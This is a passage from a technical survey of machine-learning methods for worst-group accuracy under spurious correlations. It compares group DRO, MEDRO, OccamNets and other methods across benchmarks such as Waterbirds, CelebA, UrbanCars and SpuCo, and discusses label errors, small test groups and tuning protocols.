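The first comparison used Waterbirds and CelebA, a pretrained ResNet-50 and a strong penalty on large parameters. On CelebA, MEDRO reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 85.7% for group DRO and 39.2% for ERM. On Waterbirds, the figures were 86.3%, 84.1% and 23.5%, respectively. MEDRO's average accuracy was 1.5 points below group DRO's on CelebA and 1.9 points below on Waterbirds. Over five runs, the gain over group DRO was clearly larger than chance variation would explain on CelebA, but not on Waterbirds. The researchers had also chosen $\gamma$ on these two datasets, while group DRO kept its original settings.

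A second comparison covered eight datasets and tried 16 random combinations of MEDRO settings on each. Three of the datasets are new here: NICO++ (objects in various surroundings), CheXpert (chest X-rays) and Living17 (17 categories of animal). To separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra heads, Jeong and colleagues also trained a network with several heads, each using the ordinary group DRO objective, and averaged the heads' scores. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

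| Dataset | Group DRO, one head | Group DRO, several heads | MEDRO, averaged | MEDRO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| CelebA | 89.0 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| CivilComments | 70.6 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| MultiNLI | 76.0 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| MetaShift | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| NICO++ | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| CheXpert | 74.5 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
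| Living17 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Average | 67.4 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 70.0 |

The extra heads alone added 0.4 points on average, helping on four datasets and hurting on the other four. MEDRO added another 1.7 points and beat the multi-head control on all eight datasets, although on half the difference was within the variation between runs. Its largest gain came on Living17, which has no recorded spurious attribute, so that gain may have little to do with spurious correlations.

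Jeong and colleagues conclude that MEDRO's advantage comes mainly from its objective, not its architecture. The control rules out a simple benefit from averaging several heads, but its heads all learned the same task from the same features and differed only in their random starting values. They were therefore unlikely to specialise, which makes the 0.4 points a poor estimate of what specialised heads can contribute.

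The comparison on eight datasets lacks two other controls. One is ERM with several heads, which a two-by-two design needs. The other is MEDRO's objective with a single head, which would show whether the objective's partial return to reweighting explains some of the gain. This is plausible because plain reweighting with one head averages 68.7% on the same datasets, more than either version of group DRO.

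It is also hard to tell whether the gate's extra half point comes from the change in architecture or from training on the validation group labels. The gate is the only part of MEDRO that necessarily changes the finished network and the only part trained on those labels, which the other versions use only to choose settings.

### OccamNets with five training methods

In 2022, Shrestha and colleagues ran a more complete comparison of training methods across architectures. They trained a ResNet-18 and its OccamNet version with five methods each, and tuned the two networks separately. The OccamNet version predicts at several depths and restricts the image regions it uses.

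Besides ERM and group DRO, the methods were group upweighting (a form of reweighting), spectral decoupling and predictive group invariance (PGI). Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs to discourage the network from relying on only its strongest features. PGI penalises differences between the predictions for easy and hard groups within a class. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on test images where the training correlation does not hold.

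| Training | Biased MNIST, ResNet / OccamNet | COCO-on-Places, ResNet / OccamNet | BAR, ResNet / OccamNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.8 / 65.0 | 35.6 / 43.4 | 51.3 / 52.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 37.1 / 55.2 | 35.4 / 39.4 | 51.3 / 52.3 |
| Group upweighting | 37.7 / 65.7 | 35.2 / 42.9 | 51.1 / 52.2 |
| Group DRO | 19.2 / 29.8 | 35.3 / 40.7 | 38.7 / 52.9 |
| PGI | 48.6 / 69.6 | 42.7 / 43.6 | 53.6 / 55.9 |

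The OccamNet scored higher than the ResNet with every method on every dataset. Group DRO, however, did badly on Biased MNIST with both networks. The OccamNet trained with group DRO scored 10.6 points higher there than the ResNet trained the same way, but 35.2 points lower than the OccamNet trained with ERM. On BAR, group DRO lowered the ResNet's score by 12.6 points compared with ERM but did not lower the OccamNet's. On COCO-on-Places, it barely changed the ResNet's score and lowered the OccamNet's by 2.7 points.

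The two families can work together, as results with PGI show. On Biased MNIST, PGI added 11.8 points to the ResNet and 4.6 to the OccamNet, so the gains overlap but both methods help. On COCO-on-Places, the overlap was almost complete. PGI alone gained 7.1 points, the architecture alone 7.8 and the combination 8.0. The combination still had an advantage over PGI alone, because PGI lowered the ResNet's accuracy on familiar backgrounds by 7.4 points but the OccamNet's by only 1.2. On BAR, the combination gained 4.6 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, but the excess is too small to distinguish from chance.

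### Tested explanations for the disagreement

Group DRO beats ERM by almost ten points on average in MEDRO's experiments, where adding extra heads makes little difference. In the OccamNet experiments, the architecture has the largest effect, and group DRO either doesn't help or makes results worse.

Shrestha and colleagues believe group DRO failed on Biased MNIST because the dataset has so many groups. They put images in the same group only if the digit and all six spurious factors matched, which allows ten million groups for 50,000 training images. If the factors vary independently, about 73% of the images fall into ten groups of about 3,700 each, in which every factor has the value usually paired with the digit. Another 23% depart from that pairing in one factor and form 540 groups of about 21. The remaining 1,600 or so images are mostly alone in their groups, but those groups make up nearly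 three quarters of all the groups that contain any images. Training on the worst group can therefore mean giving extra weight to individual images.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) provide some earlier evidence for this explanation in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, a retitled version of the study that introduced Biased MNIST. Group DRO's accuracy fell as they used more spurious factors to define the groups. But even with a single factor, and so at most 100 groups, it averaged 27.2%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training.

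They also tested group DRO on questions about photographs, where ordinary training scored 44.8%. Group DRO scored 46.9% with 2 groups, 10.8% with 115, 28.6% with 1,833 and 19.4% with 133,328. It did much worse with 115 or more groups than with 2, but its lowest score came with 115 rather than 133,328. Each division also used a different kind of group, so the number of groups may not be the only reason the scores differ.

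The number of groups cannot be the whole explanation. Group upweighting used the same tiny groups on Biased MNIST in 2022 and did no worse than ERM, so any harm from them must depend on how group DRO uses them. COCO-on-Places and BAR had only two groups each. For BAR, Shrestha and colleagues defined the hard group as the 20% of training photographs with the highest loss after a short first round of training. Giving those photographs more weight could not break the correlation between action and place, because the training set contained no counterexamples to it.

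Weak regularisation is another possible cause, since it can cancel group DRO's advantage over ERM. Shrestha and colleagues tried lower learning rates and penalties up to 200 times the usual strength on Biased MNIST, and for the ResNet on BAR, but group DRO's accuracy stayed low, so weak regularisation is unlikely to be the cause in those cases. They do not report the same check for COCO-on-Places, where group DRO and ERM perform almost equally with the ResNet, as they would if the network fit the training data almost perfectly.

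The choice of measure explains little of group DRO's poor performance in the OccamNet experiments. They used an average, which group DRO could in principle lower while raising worst-group accuracy. But on Biased MNIST, group DRO lowered the ResNet's accuracy for all six spurious factors, both on images where the factor matched the digit and on images where it did not. For digit size, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 55.0% on matching images and from 31.3% to 15.2% on the rest. Group DRO can also raise an average, as it did in the 2021 experiments, where the plain average over CelebA's four groups rose from 80.3% to 88.5%.

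### Untested explanations

Pretraining may account for part of the disagreement. MEDRO's main experiments used networks pretrained on large general collections of images or text. The OccamNet experiments used pretrained networks only for BAR, where the architecture's advantage under ERM was just 1.3 points. A pretrained backbone may already represent the core feature, in which case a worst-group objective only has to change how much the network relies on it. A network trained from scratch has to learn that feature, and restricting which image regions it uses could affect what it learns. Nobody has tested this by crossing pretraining with both the objective and the architecture.

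A difference in pretraining makes MEDRO's lead over group DRO misleading on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides from several hospitals. MEDRO reached 87.8% on a new hospital, compared with 68.4% for group DRO. But Jeong and colleagues pretrained their network for this test, and pretraining alone raised ERM from 70.8% to 84.2%. MEDRO's lead over pretrained ERM was only 3.6 points.

The two studies also changed different parts of the network. Extra heads receive the same features as a single head, so they don't remove the background from them. An OccamNet can exclude parts of the background, which helped most on datasets with pasted-in spurious features. So the small effect of extra heads and the large effect of an OccamNet may both be real. A direct test would be to train a pretrained OccamNet on Waterbirds and CelebA, with and without group DRO, alongside an ordinary network with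 the same pretraining.

### A worst-case gate for separate models

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, apply a worst-case objective to the gate alone. They train one generative model on each dataset, freeze these models as experts, and combine them with a gate $g$:

$$\pi_g(x)=\sum_k g(x,k)\,\pi_k(x),\qquad \min_g\max_\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_g).$$

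Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that expert $k$ gives to a text $x$, and $p_\lambda$ is a mixture of the datasets with weights $\lambda$. The gate minimises the divergence from the worst mixture. As with group DRO, the worst mixture consists of a single dataset, so training shifts weight towards whichever dataset the combined model fits worst.

They prove that the gate must depend on the input. If the datasets do not overlap and expert $k$ has error $\varepsilon_k$, a gate with fixed weights has a worst-case error of at least $\log\sum_k e^{\varepsilon_k}$. For three experts with an error of 0.1 each, this is about 1.2. For an even mixture of such datasets, their bound for the best input-dependent gate is 0.1. This favourable case requires being able to tell from an input which dataset it came from, whereas a Waterbirds group depends partly on the label to be predicted.

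Cortes and colleagues tested the method on sequences of numbers that counted either up or down. The gated model had a lower loss than single models trained on equal parts of both, on every test mixture. It also did better than larger single models trained on the exact test mixture when the two kinds of sequence were about equally common, but worse when one kind dominated.

During training, the worst-case weights settled at about half for each kind of sequence, the same mixture used to train the first set of single models. Those models were therefore already close to a single network trained for the worst case, yet the experts and gate still did better. This suggests that the architecture itself helped. But the two tasks contradicted each other by design, which gives separate experts an unusually large advantage, and neither task involved a spurious feature.

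## What the benchmarks contain and what they measure

The OccamNet and MEDRO studies may have disagreed partly because they used different datasets. A worst-group score depends not only on how much the network relies on the spurious feature, but also on how researchers built and labelled the dataset and how many test images each group has.

Several newer benchmarks supplement Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) introduced UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced SpuCoMNIST and SpuCoAnimals, along with the SpuCo software package, in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*. Joshi, Xue and colleagues added SpuCoSun in a later version of that study, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*.

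| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Groups | Training examples that follow the correlation | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | toxic or harmless comment | mention of a group such as women or Muslims | 4 in the simplest division | as found in the comments | depends on the division |
| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoor or outdoor surroundings | 4 | most; varies by version | varies by version |
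| Coloured MNIST | handwritten digits in 2 to 10 classes | colour | 4 to 100 | varies; 99% in one version | varies by version |
| UrbanCars | city or country car | background; object beside the car | 8 | 95% for each feature | 10 images |
| SpuCoMNIST | handwritten digits in 5 classes | background colour | 25 | 99.5% | about 0.1% of a class |
| SpuCoAnimals | landbird, waterbird, small dog or big dog | water or land; indoors or outdoors | 8 | 95% | 500 images |
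| SpuCoSun | 4 types of place | object added to the scene | 16 | 98.5% | 0.5% of a class |

Researchers added the spurious features in UrbanCars, SpuCoMNIST and SpuCoSun, so they know exactly how strongly those features correlate with the label. SpuCoAnimals uses unaltered ImageNet photographs, and its group labels come from CLIP's classification of each background.

WILDS and SubpopBench are collections of datasets that test different things. Joshi, Xue and colleagues point out that most of WILDS tests networks on new domains, such as slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. SubpopBench covers several kinds of change in the mix of groups, including spurious correlation. An average score over either collection is therefore a poor measure of reliance on spurious features.

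### Spurious features, rare classes and hard groups

A network may do badly on a group because it relies on a spurious feature, because the group's class is rare, or because the group's images are hard to classify whatever the background. Researchers usually take a low worst-group score as a sign of the first cause.

Class imbalance alone can produce a very low score. Suppose 85% of people in a dataset are not blond, as in CelebA, and the network sees a single number for each person. The number follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on −1 for people who are not blond and on +1 for blond people. Gender is unrelated to both the number and the label. The rule with the highest average accuracy answers "blond" only if the number exceeds

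$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 0.87.$$

This rule is right for 96.9% of people who are not blond but only 55.3% of blond people. Average accuracy is 90.7% and worst-group accuracy is 55.3%, even though there is no spurious feature. Balancing the classes moves the threshold to zero and brings accuracy in every group to 84.1%. In a table of results, this would look like a 29-point gain in robustness for a loss of about 7 points in average accuracy.

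Comparing the groups within one class helps to distinguish the effect of class imbalance from that of reliance on a spurious feature. In CelebA, class imbalance lowers accuracy equally for blond men and blond women, while reliance on gender lowers it for blond men in particular. Both effects affect the same images in Waterbirds and CelebA, because the smallest group belongs to the smaller class.

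UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals give every class the same number of training images, and SpuCoAnimals also has 500 images in every minority group. When Joshi, Yang and colleagues trained a network on SpuCoAnimals from scratch with ERM, it correctly classified 33.2% of landbirds on water, 12.5% of waterbirds on land, 10.2% of big dogs indoors and 8.3% of small dogs outdoors. Rarity cannot explain these differences, because the four groups are the same size. The researchers attribute them to how easy the core and spurious features are to learn, though the two bird figures varied by about ten points between runs.

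### What a high score leaves open

A network can also rely on a spurious feature and still score perfectly. Let $c$ be +1 or −1 according to the bird and $s$ according to the background, and suppose the network predicts from the sign of

$$z=2c+s.$$

The sign of the score always matches the bird, so accuracy is 100% in every group, even though the background shifts every score. If poor light reduced the bird's signal to a quarter of its strength, the score would be $0.5c+s$, and the network would get every minority example wrong. High worst-group accuracy therefore shows that reliance on the background causes few errors on the test images, which may be clearer than the images the network is used on later. Changing the background behind the same bird and counting how many predictions change would measure the reliance more directly.

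The score also doesn't show whether a model relies on features that nobody has listed. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), standard evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, and provide little evidence of whether it uses meaningful features instead.

Researchers had used ImageNet for more than a decade when Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many of its training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a transparent watermark to all the validation images, the overall accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

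### Label errors

Earlier work on worst-group training traced an odd result on Waterbirds to three landbird species mislabeled as waterbirds. A text search for "tern" probably caused the error. The list of waterbirds in *Just Train Twice* includes terns, and a table of all 200 species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water birds. All three names contain the letters "tern". The same table marks the Green-tailed Towhee, whose name lacks those letters, as a land bird.

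These labeling errors are common enough to affect scores. The 5,794 test images include about 29 per species, so the three species account for about 87 of the 1,284 waterbirds, and for about 43 of the 642 waterbirds on land if they are evenly spread. A network that classified every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on waterbirds on land. The best published results, such as 91.4% for group DRO and 92.9% for DFR, are close to that. A network can exceed 93% because the training labels contain the same mistake, so it can learn to classify meadowlarks as waterbirds. Small differences between the top scores may therefore partly reflect how well each method learns the wrong labels.

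Other errors probably matter less. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of the species labels in the underlying bird dataset are wrong, but confusing one gull with another does not change the waterbird label. Some background labels are also doubtful. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows "water" backgrounds that are mostly vegetation or sand, and suggests that such images may be why its inferred groups worked better than the official ones on Waterbirds.

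SpuCoAnimals inherits errors from ImageNet, where *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of wildlife images were mislabeled. Error rates were lower for birds than for most animals, and were below 5% in 65% of the bird classes. In the "crane" class, 22% of the images were mislabeled, but they showed herons and egrets, which are also waterbirds.

Even very rare label errors can matter when the correlation is strong. On SpuCoMNIST, mislabelling 0.1% of the training images lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9% for group DRO and from 76.8% to 64.2% for group balancing. True exceptions to the correlation make up only 0.5% of the data. Most mislabelled images come from the majority groups and end up in the minority groups of another class, where they make up about a sixth of the examples.

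### Small test groups

A worst-group score rests on the images of a single group, which may be few. If a network classifies a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ test images correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Garg and colleagues use the same expression as the tolerance in their stopping rule. For 90% accuracy on the 642 waterbirds on land, the margin is

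$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{642}}\approx0.023,$$

so the interval runs from 87.7% to 92.3%. CelebA has 182 blond men in its validation set and probably about as many in its test set, which is almost the same size. A score of 88% would then have an interval from about 83% to 93%, wide enough to contain most of the better results on that dataset.

Repeating the training with different random seeds does not measure this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test images. But two methods tested on the same images tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the difference between them is more certain than you would conclude from their separate intervals. A test using only the images on which they disagree would show how much more certain it is.

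Taking the lowest of several measured accuracies biases the result downward. Joshi, Xue and colleagues list 1,000 test images for UrbanCars, or 125 in each of eight groups. If the true accuracy were 80% in all eight groups, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 75%.

Validation groups can be even smaller. In the first description of SpuCoAnimals, the validation set has 525 images per class in the same 20-to-1 ratio as the training set, so each minority group has 25 images. One image changes that group's accuracy by four percentage points, enough to affect which settings look best. The later description calls the validation groups balanced, but 525 images cannot be divided equally between two backgrounds.

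### What pretraining contributes

Most results on Waterbirds come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many classes of bird. Joshi, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiments with networks trained from scratch. Worst-group accuracy fell from 85.7% to 50.7% for group DRO and from 90.6% to 50.8% for DFR. Random guessing would score about 50% in every group. Even balancing the groups exactly gave only 50.6%, which the researchers attribute to the small dataset and how hard it is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. High scores on Waterbirds therefore show that a method can use features from pretraining, but they are poor evidence that it can help a network learn the core feature.

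A larger dataset makes training from scratch more informative. When networks were trained from scratch on SpuCoAnimals, worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ERM and 41.1% with group balancing, compared with 25% for guessing. For the later experiments, Joshi, Xue and colleagues started from CLIP's image network, to avoid testing on pictures that an ImageNet network had already been trained on. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 39.0% with ERM and 69.9% with group balancing.

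This choice removes one overlap but adds another, since CLIP also supplied the group labels. A CLIP network is likely to distinguish the labeled backgrounds well, which could help methods that infer groups from its features. Pretraining data can also contain the spurious feature itself. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that adding the watermark raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, even though CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet. They also found carton photographs with watermarks in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some CLIP models.

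### Two spurious features at once

Each image in UrbanCars shows a car in the centre and another object to its right. The task is to classify the car as a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a van or pickup truck. In the training set, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of images, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two match independently, so both match in 90.25% of images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%.

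Li, Evtimov and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here because it mostly reflects images in which neither feature matches. They start from accuracy on the training mix and measure how far it drops when the background, the object or both are unusual. The 2023 supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives these results, averaged over six runs:

| Training | Accuracy on the training mix (%) | Drop, unusual background (points) | Drop, unusual object (points) | Drop, both unusual (points) |
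|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 37.6 |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When its first model was trained for one pass over the data, JTT relied less on the background and slightly more on the object. With two passes, it relied less on the object and much more on the background. The two-point increase in reliance on the object could easily be chance, since each combination of usual or unusual background and object has at most about 250 test images. The eight-point increase in reliance on the background is harder to attribute to chance.

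Accuracy on images in which both features are unusual rose from 28.4% with ERM to 42.5% with the two-pass version of JTT, while accuracy on images with only an unusual background fell from 82.3% to 71.3%. Reporting only the first accuracy would hide the decline in the second.

Balancing one feature can shift a network's reliance to another because the other correlations remain. If training balances only the backgrounds, the object still matches the type of car 95% of the time, so a network that had relied on both features may come to rely more on the object. JTT could cause a similar shift if its first model's mistakes mostly reflect one of the features.

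Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, creates edited training images by swapping backgrounds and objects between the classes. It trains one last layer for each kind of edit and one for unedited images, and another classifier predicts which kind of image the network has received. The method passes the test, but anyone using it must know both spurious features in advance, and on UrbanCars it also uses the outlines of the cars and objects. When the researchers froze the backbone, the drop for images in which both features were unusual was 43.3 points, so separate last layers were not enough by themselves.

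Joshi, Xue and colleagues found that much of the original difficulty came from poor tuning. Trying 16 random combinations of settings for each method raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 23 points over the earlier results. They did not report the drop for each feature, but its maximum can be calculated from their scores. Progressive data expansion (PDE), which trains first on a small balanced set and then gradually adds the rest, reached 84.3% in the worst group and 92.2% on average. No group scored below 84.3%, so neither feature alone can cause a drop of more than 7.9 points, which is less than either drop under ERM in the original experiments.

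SPARE passes by the same reasoning, with a limit of 9.8 points. It infers groups by clustering a network's outputs early in training, then balances the clusters. This result is less certain because SPARE's worst-group accuracy varied by almost four points between runs. JTT's limit is 23.6 points, so its scores are inconclusive. All these methods benefited from validation labels for both features.

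There is no such guarantee when some spurious features are unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any set of image edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that the field lacked a theory of when reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a network may even rely less on a strong shortcut when it is combined with a weak one, but its experiments do not explain how the two interact.

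### What SpuCo varies

In the later SpuCo study, Joshi, Xue and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to compare eight methods and ERM on five datasets. They varied how early a network learns the spurious feature and compared datasets with different numbers of classes and groups.

SpuCoSun has two versions for the first of these tests. In both, the network must classify scenes as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure, and each class usually appears with a certain kind of object drawn by an image generator. The object paired with recreational scenes is always a golf ball in the fast version, but may be a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball in the slow version. The network therefore takes longer to learn what the objects in the slow version have in common, though this is still easier to learn than the scene.

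With the fast feature, the three methods that infer groups (JTT, EIIL and SPARE) averaged 64.7% worst-group accuracy, almost the same as the 65.0% for the three methods given training group labels. With the slow feature, the methods that infer groups averaged 61.3% and those given labels averaged 67.7%. JTT fell from 63.5% to 55.8% and SPARE from 66.3% to 62.2%, but EIIL rose slightly, from 64.4% to 65.9%.

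The researchers confirmed that methods that infer groups placed more minority examples in majority groups when the spurious feature was slow to learn. They attribute this to early models already relying partly on the core feature.

On SpuCoMNIST, Joshi, Yang and colleagues made the coloured part of the background harder to learn by varying its position. When the position varied little, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 44.6% to 82.7%. When it varied a lot, ERM alone reached 86.4%, while JTT averaged 32.5% and its results differed enormously between runs. A method that infers groups can therefore do serious harm when the network hardly relies on the spurious feature.

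To study the effect of the number of groups, the researchers compared the gap between average and worst-group accuracy across datasets. The last column gives the mean gap over the eight methods, calculated from the researchers' published scores.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 6.9 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 12.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 13.0 |
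| SpuCoSun (slow) | 4 | 16 | 15.1 |

Most of the increase in these figures occurs between four and eight groups, although Joshi, Xue and colleagues describe it as almost linear. They suggest that having more minority groups makes it harder to find settings that suit all of them. Group DRO also gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size and class. This cannot happen in Waterbirds or CelebA, because each class has only one minority group.

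Part of the gap is probably statistical bias, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to fall below the true minimum. On UrbanCars, this bias could account for up to about five of the 12.7 points. The datasets also differ in difficulty, correlation strength and pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that a controlled comparison is impossible because changing the number of groups changes other properties too.

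They also report that with four classes instead of two, methods with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower average accuracy. But in the final scores on SpuCoAnimals, this pattern depends on JTT, which had the lowest worst-group accuracy and the highest average accuracy of the eight methods. Among the other seven, higher worst-group accuracy went with slightly higher average accuracy.

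## Comparisons of many methods under one protocol

Scores from separate papers can't simply be ranked, even when the papers use the same images. For example, group DRO's published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 76.9% to 91.4%, and most methods proposed as alternatives to it have scores within that range.

### One method, many scores

The table below gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent. Most of the figures come from experiments described earlier. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues added another experiment in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They tuned group DRO's learning rate, its penalty on large parameters and its adjustment for small groups, but did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy.

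| Source | Settings | ERM | Group DRO | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 16.9 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | one pass through the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | strong penalty, adjustment for small groups | – | 90.5 | – |
| Sagawa and colleagues | search over settings | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 |
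| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 random combinations for each method | 85.5 | 87.1 | 1.6 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | search for group DRO only | 68.8 | 90.6 | 21.8 |
| Jeong and colleagues | strong penalty | 23.5 | 84.1 | 60.6 |
| Jeong and colleagues | eight-dataset comparison | 69.1 | 78.6 | 9.5 |
| Garg and colleagues | quoted from earlier work | 63.3 | 90.7 | 27.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | quoted from earlier work | – | 86.5 | – |

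The first three rows come from the main table of the 2019 paper, where group DRO varies by nine points. The two results from Jeong and colleagues come from one paper but differ by 5.5 points. Their first experiment followed the strong-penalty recipe from 2019 and came within half a point of the original result, while the second followed the protocol of a larger benchmark. The 5.5-point gap is more than twice the 2.2 points by which their method, MEDRO, beat group DRO in the first experiment.

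Group DRO's lead over ERM varies even more, from 1.6 to 79.3 points, because settings that suit one method can make the other perform badly. The lead also depends on how much each method is tuned. In their 2019 search on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for ERM, each with a fixed learning rate. For group DRO, they also tried five non-zero adjustments for small groups at the strongest penalty, for a total of eight combinations. When Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each method, nearly all of the lead disappeared.

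Figures copied from other papers add another problem, because their origin is sometimes unclear. Garg and colleagues credit their 90.7% to the 2019 paper, but the nearest figures in its tables are 90.5% and 91.4%. They also give an uncertainty of 0.4 points, while the 2019 paper gives 1.1 points for its 91.4%, calculated from the number of test images. The 90.7% probably comes from a later rerun.

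Zhao and colleagues write that, for a fair comparison, they take baseline results from the original papers whenever available. However, the 86.5% they quote for group DRO does not appear in the tables of the original 2019 paper. Their own method scored 90.8% on Waterbirds, which is 4.3 points above that figure but 0.6 points below the best group DRO result from 2019. They also ran their method on a vision transformer, whereas the 2019 experiments used a ResNet-50, so either gap could come from the network rather than the method.

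Researchers who copy results from other papers also miss smaller differences in training. For example, Sagawa and colleagues trained without data augmentation, while Garg and colleagues trained their classification tree on randomly cropped and mirrored images.

### Nineteen methods on eight datasets

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench, a large shared benchmark for such methods. Jeong and colleagues list results for 19 existing methods on eight of its datasets. The next table shows seven of them, again as worst-group accuracy in per cent. LISA trains on blends of examples from different groups.

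| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift | NICO++ | CheXpert | Living17 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 82.6 | 37.6 | 50.2 | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| JTT | 72.0 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 69.1 | 83.6 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| DFR (last-layer retraining) | 91.0 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 23.7 | 71.7 | 29.0 | 66.2 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 37.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 67.4 |
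| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 75.3 | 30.7 | 67.8 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 85.6 | 41.9 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 68.7 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.5 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 84.1 | 42.7 | 75.6 | 29.8 | 69.3 |

The clearest result is that the last five methods average 9 to 12 points higher than ERM. Blending examples alone does not explain LISA's score, since Mixup, which blends examples regardless of group, averages only 57.7%.

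The order among the better methods is much less certain. Six methods each lead on at least one of the eight datasets. DFR scores highest of the 19 methods on Waterbirds and CelebA but second lowest on NICO++, perhaps because it cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves too little data when some groups are tiny. Without NICO++, DFR would move from seventh to fourth place in the average.

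Waterbirds has a similar influence at the top of the ranking. The six methods with the highest averages are within 1.9 points of one another, but without Waterbirds they are within 0.7 points, and reweighting falls behind resampling. Much of the apparent difference between them therefore comes from one dataset of artificial images.

Many of the remaining differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, LISA scored 73.7% and resampling 73.3%, with deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 points over three runs. Group DRO, resampling and reweighting scored the same on MetaShift. On Living17, reweighting has the same score and deviation as ERM, probably because the dataset has no recorded spurious attribute and the weights had nothing to correct. On NICO++, four methods scored 40.0% with a deviation of zero, which suggests that the worst group had very few test images.

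Using the same protocol for every method does not guarantee that each one performs at its best. Reweighting and resampling both make the groups count equally, yet reweighting leads by 9.2 points on Waterbirds, far more than the variation between runs. Resampling reached 88.0% in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues and 87.6% in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, about ten points higher than here. Group DRO is also well below its earlier results. The settings for resampling and group DRO were probably poor on this dataset. A small deviation across three runs doesn't rule this out, because all three runs use the same settings.

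JTT's decline is more damaging because it reverses a published ranking. *Just Train Twice* reported 86.7% for JTT on Waterbirds, almost 11 points ahead of CVaR DRO. Jeong and colleagues report 72.0% for JTT, behind CVaR DRO, whose 75.5% is nearly the same as before. On CelebA, JTT still leads, but its deviation between runs is 10.2 points. Learning from Failure, which also relies on a biased first model, averages 48.3% over the eight datasets, nine points less than ERM. Methods that infer the minority groups may need more careful tuning for each dataset than a shared protocol allows.

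The ranking can also reverse when the test data come from new places instead of a new mix of familiar groups. Jeong and colleagues quote earlier results on iWildCam, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations. The average F1 score across species was 31.0 for ERM and 23.9 for group DRO. On PovertyMap, where the task is to estimate poverty from satellite images, the worst-group correlation between prediction and truth was 0.45 for ERM and 0.39 for group DRO. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training groups, so it has no guarantee for places outside them.

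### How model selection changes the order

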